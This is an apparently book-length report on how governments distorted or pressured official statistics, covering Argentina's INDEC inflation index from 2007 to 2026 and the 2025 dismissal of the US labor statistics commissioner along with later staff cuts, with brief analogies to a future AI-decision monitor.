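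Cavallo's software visited the website of a large supermarket in each country every day and recorded the price of every product. He calculated each product's daily price change, averaged the changes within each category, and combined the categories using the weights in the official index. He needed no permission from a statistical office, and anyone with a similar program could have repeated the work.

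In the other four countries, the online indexes came close to the official ones in both the level of inflation and its ups and downs. In Argentina, the online index rose by about 20 percent a year and the official one by about 8 percent. The other countries serve as a control, because if supermarket websites were generally a poor source for measuring inflation, the method should have failed in Brazil or Chile too.

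Supermarket prices exclude rent, bus fares and electricity, and the Argentine government was holding down many utility prices and fares in those years, so true inflation for the whole basket may have been below 20 percent. But this cannot easily explain the whole gap with the official figure. If supermarket goods take 40 percent of household spending and rise by 20 percent, they alone add 8 points to inflation. For the official figure to be right, all other prices, including wages paid for services, would have had to stay flat for years.

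The gap grows because each year's error builds on the last. Over a period of *t* years, the ratio of the online price level to the official one is

(1.20 / 1.08)^*t*

If prices rise 20 percent a year while the official index rises 8 percent, prices are 11 percent higher than the index implies after one year. Over the 41 months the study covered, prices rise by 86 percent and the index by 30 percent, so the true price level ends up 43 percent above the official one (1.86 / 1.30). At the same pace, it would be twice the official level in less than seven years.

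### Who gained and who lost

Owners of government bonds bore much of the effect. After defaulting in 2001, Argentina gave its creditors new bonds, some of them in pesos with a principal that rose with the official index. With inflation at 20 percent a year, someone who held a 100-peso bond for those 41 months needed 186 pesos to keep the same purchasing power, but the government owed only 130. The owner lost 30 percent of the bond's real value without the government announcing a default.

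The treasury gained what the bondholders lost, and taxpayers benefited in the short run. But many ordinary Argentines held the debt through private pension funds, which had bought large amounts of it. When the government nationalised those funds in late 2008, it became its own creditor on these bonds, so part of the later gain only moved money from one public account to another. New lenders could also see what had happened and had reason to demand higher interest.

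The false index could benefit investors who held government securities that paid out if Argentina's economy grew fast enough. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing price increases from the value of output, so understating inflation tends to make growth look higher. The government could therefore save money on one kind of debt while increasing what it owed on these securities.

Official statistics no longer counted many poor households as poor. INDEC used its own price data to value the basket of goods that defines the poverty line, and by 2013 it reported a poverty rate below 5 percent. Researchers at the Catholic University of Argentina estimated that about a quarter of the population was poor. INDEC then stopped publishing the rate.

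### What households made of the official number

Bond contracts relied on the official inflation figure, but many Argentine households distrusted it. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2016) studied how households used the figure. They examined how inflation expectations had changed after the manipulation began, and they ran a survey experiment. They randomly varied the inflation figure that respondents saw and whether it came from an official or an unofficial source, then compared the respondents' own estimates of inflation.

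People might have believed the official number or ignored it. On average they did neither. A higher official figure raised their estimates, so they still drew information from it, but they corrected for the amount by which they thought the government understated inflation. The economists describe this as Bayesian learning, in which people combine what they already believe with new evidence according to how reliable each seems. In a simple version,

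new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (official figure + suspected understatement)

where *a* is the weight that a person gives to the new evidence. Suppose a shopper believes that inflation is 25 percent, thinks the government understates it by 15 points, and sets *a* at one half. An official figure of 10 percent then leaves the estimate at 25. If the official figure rises to 12, the estimate rises to 26. A shopper who took the 12 percent at face value would have ended at 18.5.

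This correction works only if people know roughly how large the error is. In Argentina, they could compare the official figure with unofficial estimates and the prices they paid themselves. Someone reading the first report on how many decisions AI makes would have neither kind of check. People also reacted more to news of rising inflation than of falling inflation, so a government that starts reporting good results truthfully may get little credit for it.

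Contracts tied to the official index don't allow such a correction. A bondholder could be certain that prices had risen by 20 percent and still be legally entitled to an adjustment of only 8 percent. The government could therefore save money by falsifying the index even when few people believed it.

### Fines on forecasters and the index from Congress

In 2011, Moreno used a fair-trading law to fine about ten private economic consultancies over their inflation estimates, which he argued lacked a sound method and misled consumers. Most of the fines were 500,000 pesos, then worth more than 100,000 dollars. Those fined included Bevacqua, who had moved into private consulting. They also included a firm run by Marco Lavagna, who would later lead INDEC, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits* (2026). In a related criminal case, a judge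 asked newspapers for the contact details of journalists who had written about the figures. The courts later annulled the fines.

The government had some grounds to criticize the consultancies' methods, because they collected far fewer prices than INDEC and usually did not publish the details. Some also had clients who owned inflation-linked bonds and would gain from a higher index. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who had succeeded her husband as president in December 2007, told students at Georgetown University in 2012 that the country would blow up if inflation were really 25 percent. But a government that doubts an estimate can publish its own raw data for comparison, and the fines made the consultancies less willing to disclose their methods.

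Opposition members of Congress got around the fines by announcing the average of the consultancies' estimates each month without naming the firms, which sent them the figures in private. Moreno could not fine the members because the constitution protects what legislators say in office. The average, known as the *IPC Congreso* (Congress index), was 25.6 percent for 2012, while INDEC reported inflation of 10.8 percent.

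The arrangement kept an alternative figure in public view, but nobody could check it properly because readers did not know which firms had contributed or how they had measured prices. The politicians who announced the result also wanted to embarrass the government. The index was credible mainly because other sources agreed with it. Some provinces continued to publish rates well above INDEC's, as did PriceStats, a US company that grew out of Cavallo's work. *The Economist* replaced INDEC's figures with PriceStats's in 2012. Independent duplicate measurement is also one of the general protections available to an AI monitor.

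### The IMF's censure and the repair

IMF members must give it accurate economic data. On 1 February 2013 the IMF's board censured Argentina for failing to correct its figures on inflation and growth, the first time it had censured a country on these grounds. The IMF could next have barred Argentina from borrowing, then taken away its voting rights and finally expelled it. Argentina had repaid its debt to the IMF in 2006 and was not seeking new loans, so a ban on borrowing was a weak threat.

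The censure had some effect. INDEC launched a new national index in early 2014, and its first figure, 3.7 percent for January, was much closer to private estimates than the old index had been. But the improvement did not last, and for 2014 as a whole INDEC reported inflation of 23.9 percent, against 38.5 percent in the Congress index.

Repairing the index properly required a change of government. Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consultancy Moreno had fined, to run INDEC. The government declared a statistical emergency, and INDEC stopped publishing its inflation index while rebuilding it. Until June 2016, it referred users to the indexes of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. Bevacqua came back to run the technical work but lost the post within weeks, after disagreeing with Todesca over how long the rebuilding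 would take.

Once INDEC was reporting honestly, it soon published unwelcome numbers, including a poverty rate of 32.2 percent in September 2016, its first poverty figure in three years. The IMF lifted its censure of Argentina that November. INDEC introduced a new national price index in 2017, and Lavagna continued the work when he took over in December 2019. President Javier Milei kept him on in 2023, although a rival party's government had appointed him.

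The repair left INDEC within the economy ministry, and no law made its director hard to remove or gave the office sole control over its methods. The new index also relied on a 2004 survey of household spending.

### How weights alone change inflation

An old survey means old weights. Suppose that goods rise by 20 percent in a year and services by 50 percent, and that everyone agrees on these numbers. If services make up 30 percent of the basket, inflation is

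0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 50 = 29 percent

If services make up 45 percent, it is

0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 50 = 33.5 percent

The 4.5-point difference is the change in the weight, 0.15, multiplied by the gap between the two price rises, 30 points. The weights would have made no difference if the prices of goods and services had risen equally, and the heavier weight on services would have lowered measured inflation if their prices had risen more slowly. A government that knows which prices are about to rise can therefore predict which set of weights will suit it.

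Argentine households now spend a much larger share of their budgets on services than they did in 2004, when the state held down utility prices and few people owned smartphones. *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that the index still included fax machines and video rentals in 2026. INDEC had prepared an index with weights from a 2017–18 survey. *Proyecto de Resolución* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026), a request for information by the deputy Pablo Juliano, lists the main changes.

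| Category | Weight from 2004 (percent) | Weight from 2017–18 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, water, electricity and gas | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Transport | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| Food and non-alcoholic drinks | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Clothing and footwear | 9.9 | 6.8 |

The project also expanded the monthly collection from 320,000 prices in 16,700 shops to 500,000 prices in 24,000.

Any index that combines different fields has this problem. An AI monitor that averaged the share of decisions that people make in hospitals, courts and companies would get a different result from the same data if it gave companies more weight. It would need to fix the weights, and a timetable for updating them, before anyone knew whom they would favour.

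### The postponement of February 2026

The government said in April 2025 that INDEC had finished the technical work that March. Joaquín Cottani, a former deputy economy minister, put the date at June 2024. INDEC announced on 14 October 2025 that it would use the new weights from the January 2026 figures, which were due on 10 February. Some critics had already accused Lavagna of delaying the change until after the October 2025 congressional elections.

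Lavagna resigned on 2 February, eight days before the new index was due to be published. Luis Caputo, the economy minister, announced the same day that the government was postponing it. Caputo said Lavagna had wanted to go ahead, while he and President Milei wanted to wait until inflation had finished falling. He described Milei's position as a *bajada de línea*, an instruction from above. Pedro Lines, INDEC's technical director, took over from Lavagna.

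Caputo argued that changing the method while inflation was falling would mean comparing "pears with apples", and that critics could attribute any further fall to the new formula. He also said that the new weights made almost no difference, that Lavagna had agreed, and that the government had nothing to hide. The central bank had written in December 2025 that the new weights should not significantly affect the trend of inflation, although they would change how the index reacted to short-term shocks.

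Suspicion of a new formula is a real problem, especially in a country with Argentina's history. Statistical offices commonly address it by publishing both series for a time and explaining the difference, and INDEC could have done this in February. If the change made almost no difference, it could hardly have confused anyone about the trend. The argument that the timing was wrong is also weaker when the change has to wait for a good result.

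The government also had reasons to prefer the old weights. It was raising utility prices to reduce subsidies and had announced February increases of 16 percent for gas and 3.6 percent for electricity. Monthly inflation had risen from 1.5 percent in May 2025 to 2.8 percent in December. The national budget assumed inflation of 10.1 percent in 2026, about half of what private forecasters expected, according to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). Pensions and many wage agreements also follow the index.

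INDEC's staff union compared the decision with 2007, when, it said, the government had not liked the January figure either. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reports that the union's delegate Raúl Llaneza called the official explanation political and lacking in technical rigour. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) also accused the government of interference. INDEC has continued to publish the old index every month, although the post could give the impression that Argentina had stopped publishing inflation figures.

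The 2026 case differs from 2007 in an important way, because no one has produced evidence that INDEC now invents or discards prices, and the government announced the postponement openly. Anyone can take INDEC's published prices and apply other weights to them. But the postponement was still interference if the test is whose judgement prevailed. INDEC had chosen a method and a date, and the president and his minister overruled it on both. The main evidence for this is Caputo's own explanation.

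INDEC's tourism statistics had also come under pressure. They showed Argentines spending heavily abroad, which embarrassed a government that was defending a strong peso. The *Buenos Aires Herald* reports that the tourism department stopped paying for them. An unnamed official told the newspaper that Lavagna had miscalculated the figures and was working for an opposition politician, but no evidence for the accusation was published.

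### How much difference the new weights make

Outside economists have tried to calculate what the postponed index would have shown. *Tension over inflationary data casts shadow over Argentine financial market* (Otaola, 2026) reports that market sources told Reuters January's inflation would be about 3.2 percent with the new weights, while the government expected about 2.5 percent with the old ones. Martín González-Rozada, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University, estimated inflation for 2025 at 33.6 percent, against the official 31.5. A pension that followed the official index through 2025 would have ended the year about 1.6 percent lower than one that followed his estimate.

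Private estimates of inflation over Milei's whole term are higher than the official figure. The consultancy Qualy calculated that prices rose by 344.3 percent from December 2023, 15.5 points more than the official index, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. Because prices had more than quadrupled, that gap amounts to a price level only 3.6 percent higher. Another consultancy, Equilibra, found a gap of 8.6 points. The estimates cover different periods and probably use different methods.

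The highest recent estimate comes from the consultancy Altum Research, which weighted INDEC's prices by its own estimate of what urban households spend in 2026. It got 36.2 percent for the year to September 2026, compared with the official 33.4. Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, gives enough detail for a rough check. Services rose by 41.9 percent and goods by 29.2 percent. Giving services a weight of about a third, as the official index does, produces 33.4 percent, while Altum's weight of 52 percent produces about 35.8. Different weights within the two groups could account for the rest. The postponed index would probably fall between the official figure and Altum's, since its weights come from 2017–18.

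All these gaps are far smaller than the one Cavallo measured, when official inflation was less than half the rate calculated from online prices. A delay of this kind costs pensioners and workers a few percentage points over several years, while the falsified index cost bondholders almost a third of their money in less than four years. The delay is also easier to reverse, because INDEC still has unfalsified price data it can use to recalculate past inflation.

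### Where the new index stands

INDEC still used the 2004 weights in late November 2026, and the government had set no date for updating them. The government's condition for the update has become harder to meet. Official inflation was 31.5 percent in 2025. The twelve-month rate reached 33.8 percent in July 2026, according to Jueguen's *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%* (2026), then eased to 33.4 percent in September. Altum expects no change to the weights before July 2027, a few months before the next presidential election.

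Caputo has also said that the government will carry out a new household survey first. There is a technical case for this, because the 2017–18 weights are also old and predate the pandemic. But such surveys take years, and Juliano estimated that the results might not arrive until 2028 or 2029. INDEC could use the finished weights in the meantime and still adopt newer ones later.

On 24 November 2026 Diego Santilli, Milei's cabinet chief, answered senators' questions about the index in writing. He called the current index "robust" and in line with the UN's principles of official statistics, and said INDEC would coordinate any update with its main users. Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026) reports that he also said INDEC's internal technical reports and memos are not public documents. Juliano had asked for such papers, including any comparison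 INDEC had made of 2025 inflation under the old and new weights.

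## United States: the dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner in 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Department of Labor agency that measures employment and prices, reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June. The same day, President Donald Trump called the numbers rigged and ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. His main evidence was that the bureau had revised its figures, which it does every month. The figures he disliked stayed as they were, whereas in Argentina the official inflation rate fell after the government replaced the people who ran the price index.

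### How the bureau counts jobs

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. The unemployment rate comes from interviews with about 60,000 households, and the number of jobs, which Trump disputed, comes from a survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), the report that led to the dismissal, the bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The job count includes a person with two jobs twice and excludes farm workers and many self-employed people.

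The bureau measures growth among the workplaces that reported in both the current month and the previous one, then applies that growth to the previous month's total. Leaving aside an allowance for new firms, the estimate is

total this month = total last month × (*n* / *m*)

where *m* is the number of jobs those workplaces had last month and *n* the number they have now. Each workplace carries a weight, because the sample includes large firms more often than small ones.

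The first estimate for July 2025 came out 20 days after 12 July, and many employers reply later than that. The bureau therefore labels the first estimate preliminary and revises it in each of the next two months. These revisions come mainly from late and corrected replies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*.

Suppose that employers with 70 percent of the jobs reply on time and report growth of 0.10 percent. In a workforce of 160 million, the first estimate is a gain of 160,000 jobs. If the other 30 percent then report a fall of 0.10 percent, overall growth is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.04 percent, and the gain shrinks to 64,000. The revision lowers the estimate by 96,000 jobs even though every employer answered truthfully and no statistician made a mistake.

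Seasonal adjustment can also change the figures for earlier months. Payroll employment in education drops by about 20 percent when the spring term ends and rises again in the autumn, so unadjusted figures show a slump every summer. The bureau estimates the usual change for each month and removes it. It recalculates these estimates every month with the newest data and applies them to the three latest months, so July's data can change the figures for May and June.

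Businesses that have just opened are not yet in the survey's sample, and those that have closed rarely reply. To account for both, the bureau relies partly on a model based on the past five years of openings and closures. If fewer firms open than the model predicts, the survey will overstate job growth until better data arrive.

Those data come from state unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers must file. Once a year the bureau replaces its estimate for March with a count that comes mostly from these records, and adjusts the surrounding months to fit. It publishes a preliminary version of this benchmark revision in late summer and the final one the following February. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* lists the results since 1979, including these:

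| March of | Preliminary revision (jobs) | Final revision (jobs) | Final revision (percent of employment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −824,000 | −902,000 | −0.7 |
| 2019 | −501,000 | −489,000 | −0.3 |
| 2022 | +462,000 | +506,000 | +0.3 |
| 2023 | −306,000 | −187,000 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −0.4 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −861,000 | −0.5 |

### The report of 1 August 2025

The bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. Economists had expected 115,000, according to CBS News' *Employers added 73,000 jobs in July, falling short of forecasts*. The bureau also cut its estimate of May's gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and June's from 147,000 to 14,000. Together the revisions lowered the estimated gains by 258,000 jobs, so hiring that had appeared to be slowing moderately now appeared to have nearly stopped.

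The country had about 158 million payroll jobs, so the revision was 0.16 percent of employment. It looked large because the headline monthly gain is the difference between two much larger totals. An error of 0.1 percent in one of those totals is 158,000 jobs, more than twice July's gain.

The bureau also publishes a margin of error. The true monthly change has about a 90 percent chance of being within 136,000 jobs of the estimate, counting only the error from using a sample. For July, that range runs from a loss of 63,000 jobs to a gain of 209,000. The revisions to May and June, of 125,000 and 133,000 jobs, were each slightly smaller than this margin.

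The revisions announced in August 2025 were still unusually large. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the dismissal's economic effects, ranked them 28th in size among the revisions announced with 482 jobs reports since 1985. The average revision was about 79,000 jobs. The country had only about 60 percent as many payroll jobs in 1985 as in 2025, so the 2025 revisions would rank lower as a share of employment.

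The bureau said the revisions were larger than normal and attributed them to additional replies and recalculated seasonal factors. This standard explanation did not show how many jobs each cause accounted for. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) also cited seasonal adjustment, along with what economists described as a broader trend of low response rates. A breakdown in the report would have given readers figures to weigh against the accusation that followed.

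An AI monitor that depended on replies from companies would have to revise its first estimates too. It could publish the expected size of its revisions before releasing its first figure, so later corrections would surprise fewer people.

### What Trump alleged

Trump wrote on social media that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. He also wrote that the new numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He cited past overstatements of about 818,000 jobs in March 2024 and 112,000 in August and September of that year. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he later said the main reason for the dismissal was the bureau's performance under President Biden, particularly the 818,000 error.

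The timing of the corrections is evidence against the claim that the commissioner faked numbers to help Harris win the election. The bureau announced the 818,000 correction on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote, and the 112,000 correction on 1 November, four days before it. Both reduced the job growth that Harris's party could take credit for, so a commissioner trying to help her would have wanted to hold them back.

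Trump's claim that the August 2025 report was rigged conflicts with his administration's own complaint about the bureau. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) accused the bureau of publishing "overly optimistic jobs numbers" and revising them later. It argued that the first figures for May and June 2025 had helped the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, justify high interest rates. But Trump was president in May and June, so those figures had made his economy look stronger. The complaint also treats the lower, revised numbers as accurate, but these were the numbers Trump called rigged.

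The administration produced no evidence that anyone had altered a figure. Axios' *Top White House economist* (2025) reports that Stephen Miran, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, believed the jobs numbers but thought the agency needed "fresh eyes". Kevin Hassett, another senior adviser, said the main concern was the size of the revisions. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, acknowledged that revisions always happen but called some of them extreme, according to KSL's *White House defends firing of labor official*.

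### Who sees the figures, and when

Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, explained in EconoFact's *The Cost of Politicizing Economic Statistics* (2026) that a commissioner would find it hard to falsify the jobs total. Separate groups handle different industries and areas, and nobody combines their results until the last couple of days of the process. Groshen saw the numbers only once they were final. She could suggest changes to the accompanying text, but she had no access to employers' individual replies or to the programs that produced the estimates.

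Groshen has an interest in defending her old agency. But Good Morning America reported that William Beach, whom Trump nominated as commissioner in his first term, also called it impossible for a commissioner to manipulate the data. Their argument is strongest for a single month's figure, because over several years a commissioner could favour a convenient method or neglect an inconvenient survey.

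The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) requires agencies to announce a planned change in a monthly indicator's method at least three reports ahead. Under the directive, the president receives the figures through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are available. Others may see them, under embargo, no more than 30 minutes before publication. The 1985 text also bars executive branch employees, except designated technical staff, from commenting publicly until an hour after publication.

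These restrictions go back to a dispute under President Richard Nixon. In 1971 his labor secretary described the jobs figures more favorably than the bureau did and then cancelled the bureau's press briefings, according to The American Prospect's *Dispatches From Trump's War on Information* (2026). Nixon also talked about replacing the commissioner with a political appointee. A congressional investigation followed and eventually led to the directive.

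White House economic officials now receive the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, before its Friday morning publication, and sign agreements to keep it confidential. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026) notes that they also write a summary for the president. Early access gives the White House time to prepare for bad news, but the figures are already final when officials receive them.

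At 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026, Trump posted a chart that included some of these figures, from the unreleased December data. He told reporters that when people give him things, he posts them, and a White House official called the disclosure inadvertent, according to CBS News. An anonymous former BLS employee told The American Prospect that the acting commissioner threatened to withdraw the White House's early access if this happened again. The former employee also said that only the first page of the briefing had carried an embargo notice, and that the two offices agreed to put one on every page.

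The early post did not change any figures, but traders who see market-moving data early can gain an advantage. The bureau depended on the president's own staff to keep the data secret.

### How a four-year term ended in a day

The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer with 86 votes, including that of JD Vance, later Trump's vice president. Her four-year term began in January 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The law nevertheless allowed Trump to dismiss her at once. Under the statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation*, the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", and the president does not have to give a reason for the removal.

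McEntarfer first heard of the dismissal from a reporter who wanted a comment on Trump's post, and then found a short email from the White House. She recounted this at Bard College that September, in a talk covered by Treasury & Risk's *Former BLS chief recounts shock of getting fired over jobs data* (2025). Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting commissioner.

Trump could dismiss the commissioner without persuading anyone, whereas Georgiou's accusers in Greece had to persuade prosecutors and judges. A rule allowing removal only for cause would at least have required Trump to state a reason that someone could test.

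### Where the administration had a point

The administration's complaints about data quality were stronger than its accusation of fraud. KSL reported that the share of employers responding to the survey fell from 80.3 percent in October 2020 to about 67.1 percent in July 2025. A low response rate leaves more room for late replies to change the figure. It can also bias the estimate if the employers who never reply differ from those who do, and the bureau cannot be sure that the two groups are similar.

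The benchmark revisions show a larger problem. The final revision for March 2025 removed 861,000 jobs, so the survey had overstated growth by an average of about 72,000 jobs a month over the preceding year. That is almost as large as the entire job gain in the July 2025 report. The revisions for 2023 and 2024 were also downward. The federal directive requires an agency to correct preliminary estimates that show a consistent bias, such as repeated revisions in the same direction, so the White House had reason to demand an explanation.

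Overstated figures can also lead to bad decisions. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates partly by looking at employment, and it cannot wait a year for tax records. If the first estimates are too high, it may keep rates high for too long, as the administration argued.

The bureau had also made mistakes with releases. In 2024 it loaded some consumer price files onto its website half an hour early. That August it posted its preliminary benchmark revision about half an hour late, after some financial firms had obtained the numbers by contacting the agency. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Labor Department inspector general later examined mistimed releases from that year and called for further safeguards. These failures of release procedure did not make the figures false.

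Much of the problem also predated McEntarfer. The response rate had been falling for years when she took office in January 2024. The 2024 benchmark revision covered the year ending that March, so most of the error built up before she arrived. Beach pointed out that the bureau had announced a revision of about 500,000 jobs when he was commissioner, during Trump's first term.

On 9 September 2025 the bureau published a preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs. The White House (2025) called it the largest on record and proof that Trump had been right about the bureau. The preliminary figure was a record, but the final revision of −861,000 was smaller than the one for 2009. The bureau itself had found the error and published it on a date announced in its 1 August report.

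Replacing the commissioner could not by itself raise the response rate. Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, suggested that officials focus on finding better ways to collect the data. Better collection takes money and staff, and the bureau was losing staff. Groshen also warned that people who distrust the figures are less willing to answer surveys. The accusation could therefore worsen the problem the administration had complained about, although the response rate had already been falling for a long time.

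### The estimate of a $20 billion loss

Groshen and three other economists tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. Bloom and colleagues used an index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures the share of newspaper articles containing terms related to such uncertainty. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before 1 August and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of about 50 percent.

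The dismissal was one of several possible causes. The weak jobs report came out at 8:30 that morning. At 3:30 p.m., Adriana Kugler announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve's board, which gave Trump a seat to fill. He had also just imposed new tariffs on dozens of trading partners, and stock markets around the world were falling.

To remove the effect of the revisions, the economists looked at how the index had moved around earlier jobs reports since 1985. Larger revisions had accompanied slightly larger increases in uncertainty. Based on that pattern, they attributed 8.4 points of the rise to the August 2025 revisions, leaving 118.4 points that the revisions did not explain.

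They then searched Google News for articles from the week after the dismissal. Of the 253 that mentioned uncertainty, 47 (18.6 percent) also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. They therefore attributed the same share of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal. This method assigns articles about tariffs or Kugler to other causes unless they also mention the bureau or its commissioner.

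An earlier study, of which Nicholas Bloom was also an author, linked a 90-point rise in the monthly index to a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. The economists scaled this down to 22 points and to a single week, and applied the percentage to US GDP:

$31,098 billion × 0.011 × (12 / 52) × (22.0 / 90) ≈ $19.3 billion

The same method gives an estimated loss of about 31,000 jobs. The bureau's annual budget was $704 million, and the economists concluded that trust in its statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar spent on the agency. The result depends heavily on how much of the rise in uncertainty they attribute to the dismissal.

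| Assumption about the rise in uncertainty | Points attributed to the dismissal | Implied loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal caused all of it, apart from the effect of the revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion |
| Only the dismissal and Kugler's resignation mattered, in proportion to their news coverage | 83.4 | $73.2 billion |
| The dismissal's share equals its share of articles on uncertainty (preferred estimate) | 22.0 | $19.3 billion |

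The preferred estimate accounts for the tariff news better than for the weak jobs report. An article about disappointing job growth would normally name the bureau and might mention uncertainty, so it could count towards the 47 without discussing the dismissal. The earlier adjustment doesn't solve this, because it covers only the size of the revisions, and July's gain had also fallen well short of forecasts. On the other hand, the count misses articles about the dismissal that did not use the word "uncertainty". Each of the 47 articles contributes about $0.4 billion to the estimated loss, so a modest change in the search results would noticeably change the estimate.

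The conversion into lost output is also on the high side. Industrial production covers factories, mines and utilities, while most of GDP comes from services. The calculation multiplies the percentage by a full year's GDP, as if one week of higher uncertainty lowered output for a year. If the effect lasted three months, the loss would be closer to $5 billion. Bloom and colleagues reply that doubts about the bureau may outlast the news coverage, and that firms may abandon some research and training projects rather than postpone them. They also consider their estimate conservative because the public kept most of its trust in the figures.

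The dismissal plausibly raised uncertainty and did some economic damage. The $20 billion figure is much less certain. The economists call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and they did not observe any particular firm cancelling an investment. The $25 ratio also does not mean that an extra dollar for the bureau would produce $25, since the loss came from an attack on the bureau's credibility, which a larger budget would not have prevented.

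Opinion polls also suggest some loss of trust. About 57 percent of Americans trusted federal statistics in June 2025 and 50 percent in February 2026, according to American Statistical Association data cited by The American Prospect. The figures vary from month to month, and a long government shutdown took place between the two dates, so the dismissal may explain only part of the decline.

### Antoni, Matsumoto and the figures since

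Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, the chief economist of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had harshly criticized the bureau and called for cutting it with a "chainsaw". Even some conservative economists considered him unqualified and too partisan. Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators opposed it.

In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on loan to the Council of Economic Advisers. Groshen welcomed the choice because Matsumoto knew the agency and had no political publications. At his confirmation hearing in June, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

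The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so the margin, though much narrower than McEntarfer's, is weak evidence of their opinion of Matsumoto.

Michael Strain, one of Bloom's co-authors, told EconoFact in May 2026 that pressure from the Senate, investors and business leaders had made Trump back down over Antoni, and that a future president might hesitate to dismiss a commissioner over a bad number. Strain believes Trump learned from the resistance, because high inflation was hurting him politically and Trump was not threatening to fire anyone over it. The president still has the power to dismiss the commissioner, and Matsumoto serves under the same law as McEntarfer did.

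No one has found a falsified figure from McEntarfer's time or since. The final benchmark revision of February 2026 could have revealed hidden jobs, because it relied on tax records rather than the survey, but it found fewer jobs than the bureau had reported. It compares the two sources only for March 2025, so it cannot directly confirm the figures for that summer. But the bureau has continued to publish numbers that embarrass the administration, including job losses in several months and a jump in inflation.

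On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation, the bureau reported that the economy had lost 23,000 jobs in July 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 88,000. It also revised the May and June figures down by a combined 103,000, according to figures from CME Group. These were the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

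## United States: staff cuts and rewritten rules at the statistical agencies, 2025–2026

President Trump dismissed the labor statistics commissioner with one short email. Other changes at the US statistical agencies took longer, drew less attention, and did not require anyone to alter a number. The agencies lost staff, and the Commerce Department banned a method that its statisticians had used for decades. The department then dropped a rule against political interference from its scientific integrity policy.

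### Fewer people and fewer prices

The Trump administration cut more than 264,000 federal positions in its first 18 months, according to *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts. The American Statistical Association tracks the country's 13 principal statistical agencies in a series of reports, *The Nation's Data at Risk*. The first, in 2024, warned about shrinking budgets, falling survey response and weak legal protection, so the decline began before Trump returned to office. The 2025 edition found that most of the agencies had lost 20 to 30 percent of their staff within a year. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 employees to three.

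*Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the BLS and the Census Bureau were among the agencies hit hard by the cuts. In the summer of 2026 the Census Bureau had only an acting director, George Cook. Its chief scientist post was vacant, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research*. The chief scientist leads research on methods, and the post was empty while the bureau was working out how to replace a banned method.

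The consumer price index shows how a shortage of staff affects the data. In the spring of 2025 the BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it no longer had the resources. It also dropped an average of about 15 percent of its sample in the other areas. When a price is missing, the bureau normally fills the gap with the price change of similar products in the same area. If it has too few of those, it uses price changes from other areas, which is less precise. The less precise method usually filled about 10 percent of the gaps, but in June 2025 it filled 35 percent.

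The effect on the national inflation rate was probably small, because cutting a random sample by 15 percent raises its sampling error by only about 8 percent. Figures for single cities and products lose more accuracy.

The government shutdown of October 2025 did more damage. Nobody collected prices during it, and the bureau never published an overall price index or an unemployment rate for that month. Its standard method for filling in missing rents in effect assumed that rents had not risen in October, which lowered measured inflation for months.

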